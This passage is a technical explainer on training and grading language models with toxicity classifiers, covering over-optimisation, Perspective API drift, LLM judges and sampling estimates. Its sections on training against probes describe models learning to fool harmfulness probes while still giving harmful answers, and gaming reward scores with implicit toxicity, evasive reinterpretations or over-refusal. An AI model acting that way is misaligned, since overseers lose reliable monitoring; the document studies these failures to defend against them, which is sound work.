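A developer can protect some of this text by penalising only scores above a high threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 in the example, the wrongly flagged text would keep a share of about 5%, and true toxicity would still fall to 2.3%. This works only if the classifier scores openly toxic text higher than the harmless text it wrongly flags.

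In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum. Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier's output as the reward. The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability that the model would use a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress, because it directly lowers a text's probability only when the model samples that text, and the model had almost stopped sampling the listed words.

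Zhao and colleagues got the probability much lower, with little change in average reward, by training another model to find low-reward outputs and then making those outputs less likely. But this method still relies on the classifier's scores to identify bad outputs, so it wouldn't find implicit toxicity that the classifier misses. It could also find harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags and make that text less likely.

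### When another reward favours implicit toxicity

The toxicity penalty is the same for implicitly toxic text and harmless text with the same score. In the example, training does not change the ratio of 2 implicitly toxic outputs to 85 correctly scored harmless ones. The share of outputs that are implicitly toxic rises from 2% to 2.3% only because other kinds of text become rarer.

A competing reward can change that ratio. Suppose the developer also rewards engaging replies, and the implicitly toxic outputs receive an extra 0.4 because many are sarcastic jokes. No other output receives this bonus. The multiplier for implicitly toxic text is now e^(5 × (0.4 − 0.05)), which is 7.4 times as large as before.

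With the engagement reward, implicitly toxic text makes up 14.8% of outputs, and true toxicity is about 15%, up from 10% before training. The mean toxicity score is 0.052, compared with 0.053 without the engagement reward and 0.15 before training. A developer who looked only at the score would think both versions of training had worked equally well. An extra reward of about 0.31 would be enough to bring true toxicity back to 10%.

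Developers combine toxicity scores with other rewards. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a model that rewrites toxic sentences. Its reward combines a classifier's estimate that the rewrite is non-toxic with a measure of how well the rewrite preserves the original meaning. A rewrite that expresses the same contempt in polite words could score well on both measures, so developers of such systems should have people check whether the rewrites are still hostile.

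Some experimental evidence supports the formula's prediction for the case without a competing reward. In a control run in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a classifier penalty cut the share of responses that people judged toxic from 54% to 21%, but five classifiers missed an average of 86% of the toxic responses that remained.

### Over-optimisation and repetitive output

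A weaker KL penalty makes the effect of a competing reward much larger. The table shows the optimum for three values of *k*, where a higher *k* means a weaker penalty.

| *k* | True toxicity, toxicity score only | True toxicity, with engagement reward | Mean toxicity score, with engagement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 6.4% | 0.073 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 14.9% | 0.052 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 56.2% | 0.050 |

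With the engagement reward, the mean toxicity score improves as *k* rises while the output gets much worse. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising during training but quality, as measured by people or held-out tests, eventually falls (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in 2022, using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. As they optimised against smaller reward models, the score from the large model first rose and then fell.

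Over-optimisation can also produce text that is harmless but useless. A toxicity classifier doesn't check whether a text makes sense, so a polite phrase repeated twenty times may score slightly lower than a normal answer. Suppose the repeated phrase scores 0 and the normal answer 0.05. Training with *k* = 5 multiplies the phrase's probability relative to the answer's by only 1.3, but training with *k* = 300 multiplies it by about 3.3 million. The model may then start to repeat a phrase that the original model almost never would have.

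*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a real case with a different reward. A chatbot trained to write replies that users would react to with "love" began to overuse the phrase "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on this reward and to 2.8% with a high weight. Only the chatbot with the high weight began to say "bye" over and over.

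Perplexity is a poor test for this problem because repetitive text is easy to predict, so a low score can reflect repetition rather than fluency. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) compares detoxification methods on GPT-2. After training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the probability of toxicity is 0.044, compared with 0.128 for DExperts, another method. Perplexity is 14.3, compared with 25.6 for the original model, but the text is also less varied. A measure of how many different two-word sequences it contains fell from 0.87 to 0.80.

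The toxicity figures in this comparison may not be comparable with each other. The figures for DExperts closely match those of Liu and colleagues, but the expected maximum toxicity for unsteered GPT-2 is given as 0.385, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 0.527. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much better reinforcement learning is than steering.

### Testing the detector after training against it

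If a model learns to get low scores without becoming less toxic, the developer also loses a way of detecting the toxicity. Recent experiments have tested this by training a model against a detector and then measuring how well the detector still works. Several use probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input instead of its text.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared probes with a text classifier from Detoxify. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, write five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. Either the classifier or the probes then picked the least and most toxic of the five, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic one.

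After training the new model, they tested two kinds of probe that were not used in its training: held-out probes trained on the original model and retrained probes trained on the new one.

| What picked the responses | Toxicity rate | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.23 | – | – |
| Text classifier | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
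| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The text classifier reduced the toxicity rate most, but toxicity was then harder to detect from the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training with probes favors keeping the features that the probes use.

These results are weak evidence for either approach. The toxicity rate comes from 100 responses, so 0.11 and 0.14 differ by only three responses, and the researchers trained each model only once. They used the same classifier, Detoxify, to pick responses for training, grade the results and label the examples for the probes. No people rated the output, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned to write toxic text that Detoxify misses.

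Training directly on a probe's output is riskier, because the model can change its activations without changing its behaviour. Libon and colleagues studied this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) with probes for harmfulness, which in their tests mostly meant complying with dangerous requests. When they kept the probe fixed, the model soon learned to produce activations that the probe classed as safe but still gave harmful answers. When they updated the probe after each training step, harmful answers became much rarer.

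The improved models rarely refused dangerous requests and often reinterpreted them instead. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions by explaining that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, but a developer who looked only at the harmfulness score wouldn't know that the model had stopped answering the question.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) found that a harmfulness probe's accuracy after training depends on how its score is used. When training could directly adjust the activations the probe read, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the score was used only to reward the text, the AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. In both cases, a new probe could still detect harmfulness. After 400 updates of direct training,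 one original probe had an AUC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

A reward based on a frozen copy of the original model reduced harmful answers the most. It lowered the average harmfulness score on a set of dangerous requests from about 0.7 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for direct training. But models trained with this reward refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that resembled dangerous ones, compared with 2% to 10% after direct training. With much longer training, answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which also had low harmfulness scores.

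A toxicity classifier that reads finished text resembles the frozen copy, because the language model can change which texts it writes but not how the classifier scores them. The main danger is therefore that the model moves towards texts that the classifier scores wrongly. These experiments are indirect evidence about toxicity, since Fel and colleagues and Libon and colleagues tested harmfulness. Fel and colleagues also ran each harmfulness setting only once.

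### Which safeguards help

The KL penalty works well against repetition and other text that the original model rarely writes, but less well against implicit toxicity, because the original model already writes some. In the example with *k* = 5, adding the engagement reward makes true toxicity six times as high, but raises the KL divergence from the original model only from 0.12 to 0.28. Both values are small, so monitoring the divergence would not reveal the problem. A stronger penalty would limit the damage, but it would also leave more openly toxic text.

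Early stopping limits how far the model moves from its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, for the same KL divergence, an explicit penalty achieves more of the reward used in training than early stopping does, but no more true reward. The developer should use human ratings of outputs from several points in training to decide when to stop, because the toxicity score may keep improving after the outputs have started to get worse.

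Using several classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose the developer adds another classifier that gives half of the implicitly toxic text a score of 0.6, and trains on the higher of the two scores. With the engagement reward and *k* = 5, true toxicity would be about 9% instead of 15%, and nearly all of it would be text that both classifiers miss. Perspective and Detoxify would be a poor pair because they share training data. But when the developer uses the higher score, a false alarm from either classifier is enough to suppress a harmless text.

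Developers should also check how each classifier handles long outputs. If they average the scores of individual sentences, a model can lower its score by adding harmless sentences around a toxic one. Taking the highest sentence score prevents this. If the classifier reads only the opening of a text, as Hartmann and colleagues found with Perspective, toxicity later in the text does not directly affect the reward.

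A held-out classifier, used only for checking, can reveal that the model has exploited the training classifier's particular errors. If scores improve much more on the training classifier than on the held-out one, the developer should have people read the outputs on which the two disagree. Agreement is less informative because the classifiers may share errors. In the example, a held-out classifier that also scored implicit toxicity at 0.05 would make training look successful. The held-out classifier should therefore have different training data and raters.

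Fresh human labels are the most reliable safeguard, provided that people also read low-scoring outputs. In the example, about 2% of the outputs that score 0.05 are toxic before training, and about 15% are toxic after training with the engagement reward. Someone who read 20 random outputs with that score after training would have a 96% chance of finding at least one toxic text, so a small sample could reveal the failure. Measuring a smaller increase would require several hundred outputs and raters who know the relevant slang and stereotypes.

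The developer can then retrain the classifier on the new labels. Updating it without new labels is less useful. Libon and colleagues kept updating their probes on the same labelled examples, which adapted the probes to the model's changing activations but gave them no information about kinds of harmful text missing from those examples. If the developer trains the language model again with the improved classifier, the model may produce more of the harmful text that the classifier still misses, so people need to label a new sample after each round.

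## Grading a finished model with a classifier

A developer can grade a finished model by how many of its texts a toxicity classifier flags. Besides the classifier's ordinary misses and false alarms, three things can make this grade misleading. The classifier may have changed since other developers used it to grade earlier models, it may share errors with a classifier used in the model's training, or the model's output may differ from the comments the classifier learned from.

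### When the classifier changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without notice, so the same text could get different scores in different years. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts.

They started with the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from before September 2020. When they rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number of toxic ones fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The dataset originally had 25,000 sentences in each quarter of the toxicity scale, but by 2023 only 5,228 scored in the top quarter.

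Many of the new scores were clearly better. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A prompt with the misspelt swear word "mothafuckers" rose from 0.21 to 0.91. But even when the classifier improves, old and new results can't be compared, because an unchanged model will look less toxic in 2023 than it did in 2020.

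Many researchers also mix old and new scores within one result, scoring their model's continuations with the current version of Perspective but sorting the prompts into toxic and non-toxic by the older published scores. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than rescoring both prompts and continuations does, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the old "toxic" group includes thousands of harmless prompts, like the one about arthropods, that rarely lead to toxic continuations.

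Rescoring also changed how models ranked. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares language models on the same tasks, had each model write five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. HELM kept the scores each model received when it joined. In April 2023, about six months after HELM's launch, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models. The toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective counts as toxic, changed for 13 models, and this produced 24 rank changes. The table shows four of them, where rank 1 is the least toxic.

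| Model | Toxic fraction before | Toxic fraction after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |
| Anthropic v4-s3 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |

Text-curie-001 moved up 12 places because its toxic fraction fell by 0.017. Text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its fraction did not change. Models in this part of the ranking had such similar fractions that tiny changes moved them many places, while the least toxic models hardly moved. A gap of several places in the middle of such a ranking is therefore weak evidence that one model is more toxic than another.

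Copying results from older papers causes the same problem. UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, was published with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later and got 0.236. The UDDIA paper had also taken its figures for competing methods from the 2021 paper on DExperts, so its comparison probably mixed two versions of Perspective. When all the methods were scored with a single version, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its competitors than it had in the published comparison.

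Two benchmarks can also calculate toxicity differently from the same classifier's scores. If a model writes the same toxic continuation five times, HELM counts it once but still divides by five, so the toxic fraction is 0.2 instead of 1. HELM also uses Perspective's score for the first passage it picks out of a text, whereas RealToxicityPrompts uses the score for the whole text. Pozzobon and colleagues warn against comparing HELM's toxicity figures with those of papers that follow the original RealToxicityPrompts procedure.

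"On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research" recommends that researchers date their scores and publish their models' outputs so that others can rescore them. Benchmark maintainers should keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, they should rescore every model and remove or mark any they can't rescore. The same advice applies to moderation endpoints and to LLM judges that run on a provider's servers.

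### When one classifier both trains and grades a model

Hartmann and colleagues argue that using Perspective for both training and grading hides its errors. If Perspective misses a kind of hostile text, a filter based on Perspective leaves that text in the training data, and Perspective misses it again when the model writes it. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text about a minority group, the filter removes that text, and the model gets a better grade for writing less of it.

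Suppose two developers start with the same 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are toxic. Each has a classifier that finds 60 of the toxic outputs and never flags a harmless one, and the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Each developer deletes whatever their own classifier flags, which leaves 40 toxic outputs in each set. If the first developer's classifier then grades both sets, it gives the first a perfect grade and flags about 24 outputs in the second, although the two sets contain the same amount of toxic text.

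The overlap can also be indirect, as when a model is trained on labels from Perspective and then tested on a benchmark that Perspective labelled, such as RealToxicityPrompts. Liu and colleagues trained DExperts on comments that people had labelled for a Jigsaw dataset, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity with Perspective but didn't learn from Perspective's scores. Hartmann and colleagues therefore overstate the connection when they give DExperts as an example of a method trained on those scores.

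They wrote a position paper and ran no experiment to measure how much this circularity distorts grades. Their evidence is the review of 241 papers, which the first author sorted by hand into five categories.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing Perspective with other classifiers or benchmarks | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
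| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

Filtering and grading with Perspective were both common in the review. But each paper has only one category, so the counts don't show how often researchers did both to the same model. The categories are also somewhat uncertain, since those chosen by a language model used as a check matched the first author's only 80% of the time.

Existing experiments suggest that using the same classifier to reduce a model's toxicity and to grade the result distorts the grades but doesn't make them worthless. When Welbl and colleagues used Perspective for both purposes, human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen, and reading the flagged texts revealed false alarms on the word "gay". Toxic texts that the classifier misses are more likely to go unnoticed.

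A classifier can also score higher when a model from the same company labels the test texts. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the HateBench study with newer language models and nine detectors. TweetHate, a classifier for hateful tweets, performed best on the original texts, which people had labelled. On newly generated texts, which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had labelled, OpenAI's moderation endpoint came first on every measure. Becker and colleagues suspect that this happened because OpenAI models did both the labelling and the detection. However, the texts changed as well as the labeller, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

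As with a classifier used as a reward, the remedy is a held-out grader, backed by human ratings.

### When model output differs from online comments

Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments written by people. In a 2023 interview with Tech Brew, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman described the use of Perspective on generative models as a new application for a tool her team had built to help people moderate discussions.

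The RealToxicityPrompts procedure makes the model's output even less like a comment, because it cuts continuations off after 20 tokens and scores them without their prompts. If the prompt is "The only good immigrant is" and the model continues with "one who has already left", the classifier will pass the continuation because those words are harmless by themselves.

Welbl and colleagues showed human raters the prompt as well as the continuation and asked whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity. The human ratings therefore measured something slightly different from the classifier's scores. The raters also disagreed fairly often, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48.

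Classifier scores can also differ between groups of outputs when human ratings show no such difference. Welbl and colleagues had their most heavily filtered model continue tweets in African American English (AAE) and in white-aligned English. Perspective put the probability of toxicity at 0.22 for AAE prompts and 0.14 for white-aligned prompts. But when people rated 100 continuations for each dialect, average toxicity was 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for white-aligned English. The standard errors were about as large as these averages, so a real difference could exist, but the ratings don't support the gap in Perspective's scores.

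Accuracy on one model's output doesn't necessarily carry over to another's. The table shows the F1 that Becker and colleagues measured for Perspective on the original HateBench texts, and the share of each model's texts that people had labelled hateful (leaving out refusals).

| Model that wrote the texts | Hateful texts | Perspective's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.933 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.919 |
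| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.709 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.754 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 0.613 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.593 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that developers need to adapt detectors to newer models. But F1 tends to rise with the base rate (the share of texts that are hateful), and the models that wrote hateful text most often also have the highest F1. If Perspective had caught the same share of hateful texts and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones for every model, its F1 would still have been about 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for GPT-4. The actual gap between these two models is about twice as large, so the base rate explains roughly half of it.

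Model output isn't always harder to grade than human comments. Perspective's F1 on a set of human-written comments was only 0.484. HateBench prompted the models for hateful statements about named groups, which may have made the hostility easier to detect than in ordinary discussion. The two sets also differ in their raters and base rates.

### What replaces Perspective

Researchers can solve the problem of changing scores by rescoring old outputs, but they can do this with Perspective only until it closes on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to verify a published Perspective score. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone toxicity tool.

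To preserve a record of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues used it to score 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They submitted 6.2 million texts and obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, Civil Comments and HateCheck, and gives six scores and a query date for each text. It leaves out the texts, so users have to get them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

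The archive is useful for comparing a replacement with Perspective. For example, a researcher could score RealToxicityPrompts with Detoxify and find the threshold at which Detoxify flags as many texts as Perspective does at 0.5. The two classifiers could still flag different texts, and the threshold might not suit another model's output. Researchers also can't recover Perspective's 2020 scores from the archive. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison.

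No replacement does everything that researchers used Perspective for.

| Replacement | Can users keep a fixed version? | Source of the definition | Main weakness as a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, by saving a copy | Jigsaw's training data | Likely to share errors with Perspective, and covers fewer languages |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Only while OpenAI offers it | OpenAI's thirteen categories | OpenAI can change or withdraw it |
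| Open guard models | Yes, by saving a copy | The user's prompt | Different prompts can give different grades |
| LLM judge on a provider's servers | Only while the provider offers it | The user's prompt | Errors vary with the model that wrote the text |

OpenAI can change the model behind its endpoint's general name. Becker and colleagues instead requested a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which lets researchers identify the model they used. That version may not remain available, since OpenAI has already deprecated the previous model, text-moderation.

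According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier is both reproducible and explicit about what it measures and where it stops being valid. An open guard model comes close if the researcher saves the weights and publishes the prompt, but someone still has to check how well the model applies the prompt's definition. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that Perspective's flaws are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it. The number of criticisms doesn't show that Perspective was worse than closed tools that nobody can inspect.

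### LLM judges as graders

LLM judges are the most flexible replacement and often the most accurate. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), a study of moderation on the social network Bluesky, reports that in earlier studies, proprietary language models detected harmful content more accurately than commercial tools did. The results from Becker and colleagues are similar, though the differences are modest. The table gives results on the original HateBench texts.

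| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.817 | 0.918 | 0.865 |
| TweetHate | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| OpenAI's current endpoint | 0.823 | 0.854 | 0.838 |
| Perspective | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Detoxify (unbiased version) | 0.727 | 0.917 | 0.811 |

Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each classifier its highest F1 on these same texts, which inflates the classifiers' scores. The judge had no threshold to adjust, so its real advantage may be somewhat larger than the table shows. F1 fell steeply on either side of the best threshold for Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint, but the choice of threshold mattered much less for Detoxify.

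The judge's label matched the human label on 86.4% of the 7,838 original texts. Becker and colleagues then labelled 900 of their new texts by hand, 100 from each of nine language models, and the judge's label matched theirs on 87.6% of those. Most of its errors were false alarms. In the original set, it labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. In the new sample, the figures were 58 and 19.

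A judge with this level of agreement isn't accurate enough to grade a model that rarely writes hateful text. Almost half of the original texts were hateful, and the judge wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. If it made errors at the same rates on a model whose outputs were 1% hateful, it would flag about 19% of them, and only one flag in twenty would be correct. The false alarm rate would probably be lower on everyday output, because many of the HateBench texts came from prompts designed to bypass the models' safety training. Those prompts often produced swearing even when the text wasn't hateful.

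Agreement also depended on which model the judge was grading. The table shows how often the judge's label differed from the human one.

| Model that wrote the texts | Mismatches, original texts | Mismatches, new texts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 28.9% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 16.7% | 17% |
| Dolly2 | 16.5% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2% | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0% |
| GPT-OSS | – | 0% |

The reasons differ between models. With OPT, the judge mostly labelled harmless texts as hateful. With GPT-4, all the mismatches in the new sample were refusals that the judge labelled as ordinary harmless text, a much less serious error. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS refused most of the requests and wrote nothing hateful, so the judge had few difficult texts to label. Its perfect agreement on these two models is therefore weak evidence that it would correctly label their responses to harder prompts.

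A classifier can make equally toxic models look very different if its error rate differs between them. Suppose two models each write hateful text 10% of the time, and the classifier catches all of it. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless text from one model and 20% from the other, the measured rates will be about 12% and 28%, and generating more outputs won't correct them.

Language models used as judges may err in either direction. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) describes a survey by Google researchers, who found that models tuned with human feedback tend to flag too much, while instruction-tuned models tend to flag too little. A developer who compares several models should check the judge against human labels on a sample of each model's output.

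### Estimating true toxicity from a sample

A developer can correct for the errors of a classifier or an LLM judge by having people rate some of the outputs it flagged and some that it passed. The raters shouldn't know which outputs it flagged, because that could influence their ratings.

If the grader flags *F* outputs and passes *U*, and raters find a share *p* of the flagged outputs and a share *m* of the passed outputs toxic, then

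estimated number of toxic outputs = *Fp* + *Um*.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs and a classifier flags 200. Raters read all 200 and find 80 toxic. They also read a random sample of 500 from the other 9,800 and find 5 toxic.

| Group | Outputs | Rated | Found toxic | Estimated toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 80 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 98 |
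| All | 10,000 | 700 | – | 178 |

About 1.8% of the outputs are toxic. The classifier caught 80 of an estimated 178 toxic outputs, a recall of about 45%. It flagged 2% of all outputs, which is close to the true rate only because its 120 false alarms roughly offset its estimated 98 misses. A change in either number could move the flagged rate further from the true rate.

The estimate is less certain than it looks, because more than half of it rests on five texts. For a share *m* found in *n* rated texts, a standard 95% range is the Wilson interval,

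[*m* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If raters find five toxic texts in a sample of 500 unflagged outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the toxicity rate among unflagged outputs runs from 0.4% to 2.3%. The unflagged outputs could therefore include from about 42 to 227 toxic ones. Across that range, the true toxicity rate of all outputs rises from 1.2% to 3.1%, and the classifier's recall falls from 66% to 26%. The flagged outputs add no sampling error, because raters read them all.

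The main way to narrow the range is to read more unflagged outputs. If raters read 2,000 and found 20 toxic, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the range would shrink to between 1.4% and 2.3%. Even if they found none in 500, the range would still reach 0.8%, or about 75 of the 9,800 outputs.

The developer can also sample more heavily from the scores where misses are most likely. Welbl and colleagues had people rate a disproportionate number of high-scoring continuations and weighted the ratings to correct for it. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 unflagged outputs score between 0.2 and 0.5 and the other 9,000 score lower. Raters read 250 from each group and find 20 toxic in the first and one in the second. The estimate is 8% of 800 plus 0.4% of 9,000, or 64 + 36 = 100 toxic outputs. The one toxic text found in the low-scoring group accounts for 36 of these, so a developer worried about implicit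 toxicity shouldn't cut the low-scoring sample too far.

Rating errors also matter because, in the simple design, each unflagged text that raters read stands for about 20 outputs, so one wrong label changes the estimate by 0.2 percentage points. At least three people should judge each text, and the developer has to decide in advance whose judgement counts when they disagree. The interval assumes that the texts are independent, so if the model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, as in RealToxicityPrompts, the developer should sample at most one per prompt for rating.

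The same calculation can show whether a new version of the model has improved. Suppose the classifier flags only 100 of the new version's 10,000 outputs, raters find 40 of those toxic, and they again find five toxic texts among 500 unflagged ones. The share of flagged outputs has halved, but estimated toxicity has fallen only from 1.8% to 1.4%, and the new estimate has a range of 0.8% to 2.7%. The new version writes less of the toxic text that the classifier catches, but there are too few ratings to show that its overall toxicity has fallen.

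### What to report

Besides the classifier's definition, version and threshold, readers of a published grade need to know how the developer produced the texts, how independent the grader was, and how many outputs people read. The table shows what a developer could report for the first model in the example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| How the model wrote the texts | One continuation for each of 10,000 prompts, ending at a complete sentence, with the sampling settings |
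| When the developer scored them | The date, even if the classifier has a version number |
| Any link between the grader and training | Detoxify filtered the training data, and a guard model trained on different data graded the output |
| What people rated | All 200 flagged outputs and 500 random unflagged ones, with three raters each who couldn't see the scores |
| Who the raters were and how well they agreed | How the developer recruited them, the instructions, and Krippendorff's alpha |
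| The result | 1.8% toxic (range 1.2% to 3.1%), precision 40%, recall about 45% (range 26% to 66%) |

If the report compares the model with earlier ones, the developer should score all the outputs with the same version of the classifier and say so. If an earlier model's outputs were never released, the only available figures will often be old Perspective scores, which should go in a separate table with their dates. Developers should publish their models' outputs, scores and ratings where they safely can, so that other researchers can grade the same texts again when the current classifier is no longer available.
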